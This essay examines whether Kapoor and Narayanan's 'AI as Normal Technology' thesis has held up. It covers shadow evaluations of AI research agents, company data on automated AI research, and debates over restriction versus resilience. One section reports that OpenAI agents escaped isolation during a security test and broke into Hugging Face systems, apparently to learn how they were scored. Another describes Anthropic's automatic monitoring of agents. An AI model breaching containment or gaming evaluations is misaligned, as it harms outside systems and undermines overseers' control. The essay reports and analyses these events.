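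Narayanan also offered his audience some hypotheses about why AI's creativity lags behind, and said they still need testing. People seem to build complicated ideas from a few basic concepts, and they improve their understanding of a problem as they work on it. Someone can sleep on a problem and find it easier the next day, which today's models can't do. Research on "continual learning", which might be expected to fix this, has mostly focused on stopping models from forgetting.

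Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the best reply, which is that AI research may not need much creativity. Great new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is how AI advances, agents could speed it up enormously without having original ideas. Narayanan's case therefore depends as much on what AI research involves as on what AI can do.

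### Can agents answer an open research question?

Kapoor and Narayanan designed an experiment to find out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that in most existing tests, agents try to raise a score that a program can calculate. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted a few. But peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

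The team's alternative is the *shadow evaluation*. Researchers give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models, their stable patterns of behavior. Its question was whether researchers could break a persona down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, and the task was to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy falls.

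Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had full internet access, extra computing power for experiments, $3,000 to spend on the model, and six days, including a one-day extension.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except for one bug in OpenClaw that the team had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches.

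The agents tested those ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results were poor. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the alarm project, the agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, gave up on all of them, and wrote a paper claiming that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

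Neither agent started over, although the AI referee the team had given them never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Instead, they added caveats and claimed less. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had rated their early drafts favorably. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

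To check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier mistakes, the team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent found more realistic data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

### How much can two rejected papers show?

Two failures are weak statistical evidence. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of writing a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. An agent with that chance would still fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Kirgis and colleagues rely more on how bad the papers were and on the same mistakes recurring in every run.

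The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser was on the core team and had also co-written the original alarm paper. The team openly discusses these problems and its leaders' known doubts about runaway self-improvement. It recruited collaborators who disagreed with those doubts and released the reviews and much of the raw material.

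The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, so a good researcher with six days might have written a poor paper too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left time and money unused and that the reviewers mainly criticised the agents' judgement. That is a fair defence of the diagnosis, but we still don't know how people would have done under the same conditions.

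The team also did not test the strongest models. It could not include Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits what that model can do in advanced AI research. The team plans to test Fable 5 and other newer models on more papers, and the result from Opus 4.8 may not hold for long.

The AI referees raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, which goes against Narayanan's argument about work that a computer can't check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI referee could reliably tell good research from bad, a company could train agents to satisfy it, and open-ended research would become a task with automatic marking. They can't say whether the referees recognised quality or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad. But the distinction between work that computers can and can't check is a poor basis for a forecast about the next few decades,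 because it may well change.

In the keynote, Narayanan argued against automating peer review because it would give AI control over the direction of research. His objection may not stop a company from building an AI referee.

### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research. All but the last row of this table come from its June report. The last comes from a measure it introduced in September, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

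| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the code that trains a small model | 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal in advance |
| Using a weak model to supervise a stronger one | Agents closed 97% of the performance gap; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |
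| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Covers only 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn; another Claude model was the judge |
| Staff estimates of their output with AI | About 4 times as much as without it | Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic rated its own work from internal records |

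The last measure uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no use of AI to full autonomy, where AI works with no human involved. At the second-highest level, "Leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company intends the index to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement.

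OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

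Some outside academics are unimpressed by claims of AI self-improvement. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on a self-improvement "hype train". The companies have commercial reasons to make such claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it said the model had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller one. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety document never mentions this.

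Still, the company figures and the two rejected papers don't contradict each other. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people choose the questions and notice when a project is going nowhere. The agents in the experiment had to do this alone, and failed at it. Anthropic says in its own report that people still have the advantage in research taste, which includes recognizing dead ends. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a laboratory can speed up while people keep making those judgments.

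### Would the feedback loop sustain itself?

Kapoor and Narayanan apply Amdahl's law here, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. They used the same reasoning about software engineers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026), they argue that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would speed up overall progress only slightly. The size of the overall gain depends on how much of the work those parts make up.

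| Share of research work that AI does 100 times faster | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 95% | 16.8 times |

A laboratory that doubled its speed would fit their description, but one that went 17 times faster would not. Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would put the company near the bottom of the table. But that estimate counts human effort, and experiments also need computing power and time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, and that Anthropic calls this bottleneck a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

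Kapoor and Narayanan expect further bottlenecks, including some that nobody has noticed because they aren't slowing anything down yet. Few people saw how much power supply would matter until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because an undiscovered bottleneck could explain any future slowdown and nobody can rule one out in advance.

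Even if AI greatly speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous generation did, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each new generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.0, so progress accelerates. If each needs 1.7 times as much, the second takes 13.6 months and the third 15.4, so progress slows down even if AI does all the research.

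The companies' figures do not show which case is closer to the truth. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26%, which shows that people are delegating more, but not how much faster better models arrive or how quickly the remaining problems get harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a working paper by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, makes a related distinction between broad and narrow AI capabilities. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it considers what would happen if progress sped up only in the narrow ones, and calls for more data on where AI is still weaker than human researchers. Gains in efficiency alone might make models much cheaper without making them better at choosing what to study.

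Kapoor and Narayanan say that faster progress on narrow, checkable tasks is certainly possible but will not lead to an explosion. They call their experimental findings tentative and plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly, which would at least show whether agents are getting better at the work they failed at in 2026.

### Attackers do not have to wait

The other limit came up in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. Earlier technologies also led to bubbles, monopolies and contests between attackers and defenders, but cars, he wrote, did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

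Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* By their account, Thompson accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI is more dangerous than earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop harmful abilities that no one planned and that even its developers may not know about. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

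The authors answered that their views on jobs and misuse rest on different arguments. The argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations change, a process that an attacker can skip. The argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

### Resilience or restriction?

In the newsletter version of their reply, published in AI as Normal Technology, the authors list three things that can each make a government measure extraordinary: restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdening people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be.

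Their main objection to restricting AI is practical. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and the authors think open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to control what researchers publish and which models companies release, and expand those controls as the technology improved.

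They also recall the 1990s, when the American government campaigned against encryption. The government restricted exports, proposed that all encryption include a way in for the authorities, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The authors admit that history also has counterexamples, such as the expansion of police surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

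Their alternative is resilience. When malicious programs began spreading across the early internet, companies learned to repair flaws faster, test software automatically and pay people who reported weaknesses, and governments did not limit access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found more flaws than any person could. Anyone can use them for free, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

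Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, many of which have poor defences. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These steps would help whether or not an attacker got instructions from an AI model, because the attacker would still have to obtain ingredients and equipment and know how to use them.

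The comparison with fuzzers is weaker than the authors suggest. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but a person still has to work out how to exploit it and get into a network. AI agents can now do some of that work. The authors concede that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, as early computer viruses did.

A more serious problem is that resilience depends on the same institutions that "AI as Normal Technology" expects to change slowly. Anthropic reports that a security project using Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks of starting. The bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to repairing them. If a hospital needs years to adopt a helpful AI product, it may also need years to install better defences.

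This doesn't necessarily favour restriction. Suppose attackers get a new capability after three months and hospitals take three years to defend against it, which leaves them exposed for 33 months. Keeping the capability from attackers for three more months cuts that to 30, while halving the time hospitals need cuts it to 15. Resilience reduces exposure far more in this example, provided governments can deliver it. The authors doubt that the American government is good at this kind of work, which requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

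The two approaches can also work together, because a delay gives defenders time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this. They call voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could help defenders if done well, and they don't object in principle to restricting chip exports. They disagree with Thompson mostly about measures that would stop a company from releasing a model at all, and he has not said exactly which ones he wants.

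### Agents that attacked without an attacker

The debate in May was about people misusing AI. Two months later, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two other cases from 2026, involving the code-sharing service RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. LawAI warns that companies may not report such incidents unless regulators interpret the law broadly.

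The Hugging Face attack fits neither half of the authors' argument very well. It happened while the developer was testing its own system, not because a hospital or bank had adopted the agents too early or a criminal had got hold of them. Human control should be easiest during such testing, so the attack casts some doubt on the original essay's claim that control is feasible and that market pressure will encourage it. The attack does support the case for resilience in one respect, because stronger defences at Hugging Face would have helped whether the intruder was a person or a machine.

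The incident also makes some restrictions easier to justify by the authors' criteria. A rule about how developers contain agents during tests would respond to harm that has already happened, and the burden would fall on the companies that caused it. If legislators passed it in the usual way, it would not be extraordinary in any of the authors' three senses. It would also not require the government to decide who may use a finished model, which is what the authors mainly object to.

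Some companies already monitor their agents closely, but people do little of the monitoring. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. Over the month, it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. The original essay predicted that controlling AI would become a growing part of human work, but AI research at Anthropic now depends on software to do most of the controlling.

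In September 2026 several company leaders called for slower development. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for government regulation and a broad slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that labs should rely on independent evaluators. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules.

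Some of these proposals fit the criteria that Kapoor and Narayanan set out in May better than others. Letting independent evaluators into a laboratory resembles the independent audits they had already endorsed with the *AI 2027* team. A compulsory industry-wide slowdown would be much harder to reconcile with their position, because it would also burden companies that had caused no harm and would be justified largely by harm that has not happened yet. They would want supporters of a slowdown to say in advance how far the government's powers should go, including whether the government could ban open-weight models or require approval for every release.

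## Did the authors change what would prove them wrong?

Critics ask Kapoor and Narayanan what would show that AI is not a normal technology. The two similarly want people who call for new government powers to say in advance how far those powers should go. Since April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan have kept most of their claims and strengthened the one about jobs. But they have also added an exception for self-improving AI, and have sometimes described their view in ways that make it hard to refute.

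### What they said at six dates

In April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would take decades, that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies. In a note to readers, they said the essay had "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They also limited how far ahead they would look, arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

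That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated the argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when developers build it, so society has many chances to shape the results. In the main text, they apply this even to AI that improves itself. In a footnote, however, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

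In a November 2025 article written jointly with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. In June 2026 they divided software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argued that AI would not replace engineers. A month later, Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework holds until some discontinuity occurs, and that AI able to transform the economy is in one sense already here.

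The latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (10 November 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. But their four theses give no timescale and don't include the word "normal". That may only reflect the brevity of a mission statement, since they published it in a newsletter still called *AI as Normal Technology*.

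| Claim | April 2025 | Later statements | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Decades | "A couple of decades" to reorganise work (July 2026) | Kept, with an exception for a discontinuity |
| Capability limits | Trained people are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion | The limit moves as people get better tools (September 2025); AI lags on work that a program can't check (July and November 2026) | Narrowed, with a new mechanism |
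| Barriers to adoption | Every stage has its own speed limit | Instant access makes diffusion slightly faster (September 2025); deciding and delivering stay slow (June 2026) | Kept, with new mechanisms |
| Jobs | More and more work will consist of controlling AI | People will probably find new tasks until strong AGI arrives (November 2025); AI won't replace software engineers (June 2026) | Strengthened, with a new mechanism |
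| Human control | Possible without drastic policies | Not technically hard (September 2025); politically hard and not guaranteed (July 2026) | Narrowed |

The authors' statements about self-improvement are hard to compare. In the guide, they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it, but ten months later Narayanan said that companies could achieve it in the laboratory. He was probably using the term more broadly. In the guide, the authors were answering Scott Alexander, who uses self-improvement to mean AI taking over research and becoming superintelligent. The definition in the keynote also covers the automatic tuning of settings.

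Their interest in self-improvement has grown. In 2025 they said they hardly discussed it because their argument did not depend on it. By November 2026, measuring progress towards self-improvement was the first item on STABL's research agenda.

The authors moved from confidence that humans can control AI to a hope that depends on policy and political work. The guide says that controlling AI without solving alignment is not particularly hard. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or resort later to extraordinary measures that would be more onerous and less effective. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a catastrophe even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it would take hard political work.

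These statements are compatible if control is technically easy and politically difficult. Even so, "people can stay in control if they work at it" is a much weaker prediction than "people will stay in control", because if people lost control, a defender could always answer that people had not worked hard enough.

### Three tests for each change

Did the authors state a new criterion before the evidence arrived? Does the revised claim still rule out anything people could observe? Did the authors tell readers that they had changed their position?

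| Change | Stated before the evidence? | Still rules something out? | Did they call it a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit in forecasting moves with better tools | Yes, a year before AI won a major tournament | Less than before | No, they said critics had misread them |
| Instant access speeds up diffusion slightly | No | Yes | Yes, they wrote that they had been wrong |
| Strong AGI within ten years would defeat the view | Yes | Yes, with a date | No, they presented it as common ground |
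| Deciding and delivering will stay with people | Not in software, but yes in most other professions | Yes | They presented it as a new explanation |
| The framework holds until a discontinuity | Yes | Depends on what counts as a discontinuity | No |
| Economically transformative AI is already here | No | Very little | No, Narayanan called it a restatement |
| Human control depends on political effort | Partly, since the May essay came before the Hugging Face attack | Very little | No |

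The authors made their claims ahead of the evidence more often than their critics tend to suggest. They distinguished capability from reliability before AI agents did well on tests, and Narayanan's 2025 slides already named economic indicators as the measure of adaptation. The main exception is their account of software work, which they published after coding agents had spread and employment figures had come in, so its fit with those facts does little to support it.

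That account could still gain support from other professions. Narayanan told Persuasion that the three layers apply to most knowledge work, including that of lawyers and researchers. Agents have spread less far in those professions, so his claim is a prediction about them. It would be wrong if law firms came to draft most documents with AI and then cut their number of lawyers in proportion to the time saved.

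Narayanan and Kapoor have been less clear about which of their revisions change their original position. They openly admitted that they were wrong about why AI adoption feels so fast, but this had little effect on their argument. The exception for self-improvement matters far more, and they never described it as a change, though Narayanan openly included it in the first of his keynote's three main arguments.

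### An "almost tautological" thesis

The remark that most invites the charge of unfalsifiability is in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where Kapoor and Narayanan write that the core of their thesis is the causal chain from capability to social effect, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". They call this a very weak claim and say that many readers find it almost tautological. If it were a tautology, no evidence could count against it.

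On a charitable reading, the authors were describing how their claim sounds to people who share its premises. They add that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to their own adherents. If a rival view is possible, the claim must have some content, and here the content is that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The *AI 2027* team disputes this. On this reading, the authors also weren't retreating in the guide, since they had presented their view as a worldview in the original essay.

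But the original essay also offered a timescale and predictions meant to show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Once the core excludes all specific effects, those predictions can fail without counting against it. If AI beats the best human forecasters, or if offices reorganise in five years, a defender can say that the authors were wrong only about a specific impact. The remaining claim is so modest that the *AI 2027* team could accept much of it, since even in their scenario robot factories have no effect until somebody builds them.

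The protective reading fits the passage better, though the authors may not have intended it. In the same guide they repeat their forecasting prediction in full and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. It is hard to see how a view that implies no specific effects could be wrong wholesale. Narayanan also claimed in his keynote that the evidence so far is very consistent with the framework. If evidence can support the framework, it must also be able to count against it. Readers can avoid the problem by judging the forecasts separately and treating the causal chain as a way of thinking.

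The critic theahura (2026) finds a similar near-tautology on both sides. *AI is not a normal technology* reduces the dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. The post calls it "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for people if it can, and that some will if it can't. The blogger has not yet heard a reason why any given human task should be beyond AI, and suggests that developers could automate the remaining tasks by paying enough people to record themselves doing them and then training the next model on the recordings.

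This oversimplifies the dispute because it leaves out time, the subject of the authors' main claim. A society could also reserve some jobs for people whatever AI can do, as it might with judges. The recording method is limited too, because somebody must be doing a task before anyone can record it. AI would then learn each new kind of work some time after people started doing it, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan expect. Their reply would fail if a system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, but they have already accepted that such a system, which would be strong AGI, would prove them wrong.

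### From refutation to exception

Whether Narayanan's claim in the keynote can still be proved wrong depends on how people would recognise the discontinuity at which the framework stops applying. If they could recognise it only by its effects, he would be saying only that the framework holds until it stops holding. But if the discontinuity were an event in a laboratory, such as an AI system building its successor without human help, people could observe it first and then see whether dramatic effects followed.

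The 2025 texts already contained the basis for this exception. The essay did not look beyond a certain horizon and rejected scenarios of very fast takeoff, so it never claimed to describe a world in which such a takeoff had happened. The footnote in the guide then named self-improvement as the most likely source of trouble. On this reading, Narayanan was only repeating an old qualification in a more prominent place.

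According to the 2025 footnote, the thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves self-improvement. In the 2026 version, the same event could instead mark the point at which the framework stops applying. This matters because if the thesis's predictions failed after self-improvement, the failure might no longer count against it, as it would have under the 2025 wording.

Narayanan did not rely on the exception as much as he could have. Later in the talk he said there was no world in which something a company does in a laboratory would put everyone out of work. Taken literally, that leaves no room for an exception, at least for jobs. It is also a more useful claim, because events could prove it wrong. The agreement with the *AI 2027* team limits the exception too. If self-improvement led to strong AGI by November 2035 and companies deployed it, the authors could not say the result fell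 outside their theory.

### Is transformative AI already here?

Narayanan claims that AI able to transform the economy already exists. In the same keynote, he described this claim as a restatement of his argument about barriers outside the laboratory, and it does follow from that argument. If those barriers are what hold AI back, people who gradually removed them could transform the economy with existing models.

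Saying that "economically transformative AI" is already here also makes the theory harder to disprove. Most people use the term for something that has yet to arrive, and its early arrival would count against anyone who predicted slow change. If it is already here, no later system can count as an early arrival. If a company released a system in 2028 that clearly started to change the economy, a defender could reply that the potential had existed since 2026 and that people had only just begun to use it.

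One part of the statement can still be tested, Narayanan's claim that the economic potential is "not gated by capability". If he is right, people should keep getting more out of the same model as they learn to use it and reorganise their work. The GitHub data on coding agents suggest otherwise, at least for early Claude Code users, whose gains levelled off until a better model came out.

He also lists poor reliability among the barriers that laboratories will not solve. This is his weakest example, because reliability depends partly on how developers train a model, and in the same talk he recommends training agents differently depending on whether they will work alone or with people. A hospital that used a 2026 model for twenty years could change its procedures and help the model draw on its records, but the model would still be unreliable in many of the same ways. Regulation and the unwritten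 knowledge of professions are much better examples.

### Does slow change make a technology normal?

Some critics accept most of the authors' timetable and reject only the word "normal". They think slow adoption is evidence about institutions, but not much evidence about the technology. Earlier machines helped people think or spared them physical work, but AI may do the thinking itself. Yascha Mounk made a milder version of this argument to Narayanan in Persuasion. He agreed that change would take decades, but said that anything on the scale of electricity still seemed fairly abnormal to him.

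Narayanan replied that the normal tools of policy, business and human adaptation can cope with AI. If the transformation took a year or two, he said, retraining people would be too slow to help, and the only response on the right scale would be something like a universal basic income. "Normal" therefore describes how society should respond. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

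This answers part of the criticism. Slow change is a good reason to think ordinary politics can keep up, however strange the technology is. The reply is weaker where harm can come quickly. Narayanan says researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media, and the authors say an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change.

### A label with several meanings

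Even people who like the label use it in different ways. In *The New "Normal"*, a June 2026 review for the legal journal Jotwell, Paul Ohm predicts that the phrase will lead to "constructive misinterpretation" and considers this one of its strengths. He thinks it can unite people who study racial bias in AI, students and staff who refuse to use it, and state legislators who want to regulate it around the idea that society should deal with AI through ordinary politics.

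Members of such a broad coalition would accept different evidence about whether AI is a normal technology. *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* also takes the view that it is, but favours market indicators as the test. Kapoor and Narayanan look at how much people use AI and whether firms have reorganised around it. Share prices could rise sharply while firms worked as before, or collapse while AI use kept spreading. If supporters can choose their indicator afterwards, they will always seem to have some evidence for the label.

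Sympathetic readers also misunderstand the word "normal". How to Think About Technology calls the adoption of generative AI normal and even boring, while Narayanan insists that "normal" doesn't mean boring. This disagreement is partly verbal, since the first describes how people adopt AI and Narayanan describes what it may eventually do. Ohm's misreading is more serious. He quotes the authors as saying they will be better able to prepare for "whatever comes next" after a certain point, and adds in brackets that this point is when AI models achieve superintelligence. In the essay, the point is the arrival of a world with advanced AI but no superintelligence. The authors consider superintelligence an incoherent idea, but Ohm's version makes them sound as if they expect it and want to wait for it.

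Ohm also likes the label because it puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will be unlike anything before it. Mounk gave an example of why this seems reasonable. In 2017, someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. theahura replies that sceptics now have to explain why AI could not do a particular task. They may both be right, about different claims. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, anyone who says AI will never pass a particular test needs to give a reason. People who expect the economy to change within a year or two still have much more to prove.

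### Does "normal" concede too much to the industry?

Other critics think the label is too kind to AI companies. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) asks what happened between the authors' book about snake oil and their essay about normal technology. She does not believe that AI has started to work as advertised, so she suspects that society has grown used to the industry's false claims. She also thinks the label implies that technology inevitably leads to progress. She questions this by drawing on the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America. He argued that engineers presented themselves as neutral while anticipating what owners and government agencies wanted.

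Part of this rests on a misunderstanding. Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, which the authors deny, and she concedes that her reading may be ungenerous. The book is also less hostile to AI as a whole than its title suggests. Ohm describes it as two books in one, the first calling predictive tools snake oil and the second surprisingly optimistic about generative AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and they list inequality among AI's likely harms.

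Her question about power is harder to answer. The authors often say that "we" can shape how AI spreads, but a hospital cleaner and the head of an AI company don't have the same influence over it. Ohm raises this too. He would have liked less about resilience and more about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful, and he finds the later essays less angry than the book.

The November 2026 announcement is unlikely to reassure either of them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many heads of AI companies, expects superintelligence to overcome all obstacles. The other wants technology to fit existing professions and rules. Their examples of resistance that holds back progress are opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. People who share Watters's view might answer that refusing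 a technology is also a way of shaping it.

### What their current texts still rule out

The authors' most recent statements on each point leave a fair number of ways to prove them wrong:

- Companies develop and deploy strong AGI before November 2035.
- A laboratory builds strong AGI without a long period of learning from real use.
- A technical breakthrough inside an AI company soon puts most people out of work.
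- Most industries reorganise around AI within a few years.
- AI clearly outperforms trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections and similar events.
- General-purpose AI agents work well without supervision in high-stakes jobs in the near future.
- AI becomes as good at open-ended research as it is at tasks a program can check.

The claim about unsupervised agents comes from the July keynote, where Narayanan said that, for the time being, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being used where the stakes are high. An agent with all three would contradict him, though "for the time being" allows the claim to stop being true later without having been wrong. Anthropic's internal agents already come close to having all three. They are general-purpose, their work on future models could have serious consequences, and software does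 most of the checking. But people still direct the projects, so the agents are not fully automated.

Kapoor and colleagues base the claim about research on what they call a growing chasm between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly, so this is the prediction most likely to get new evidence soon. If expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, the chasm would be closing.

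The timetable has become harder to test because the authors now want to help shorten it. In the announcement, they ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for example by replacing some experiments with computer simulations. Suppose regulators adopted such reforms and new medicines reached patients in three years instead of ten. AI's benefits would arrive sooner than the authors predicted, but they could reasonably claim that their account of the barriers was right, because the speedup came from removing a barrier they had identified. They could not reasonably claim this if better models made the old obstacles irrelevant and trials sped up without any reform.
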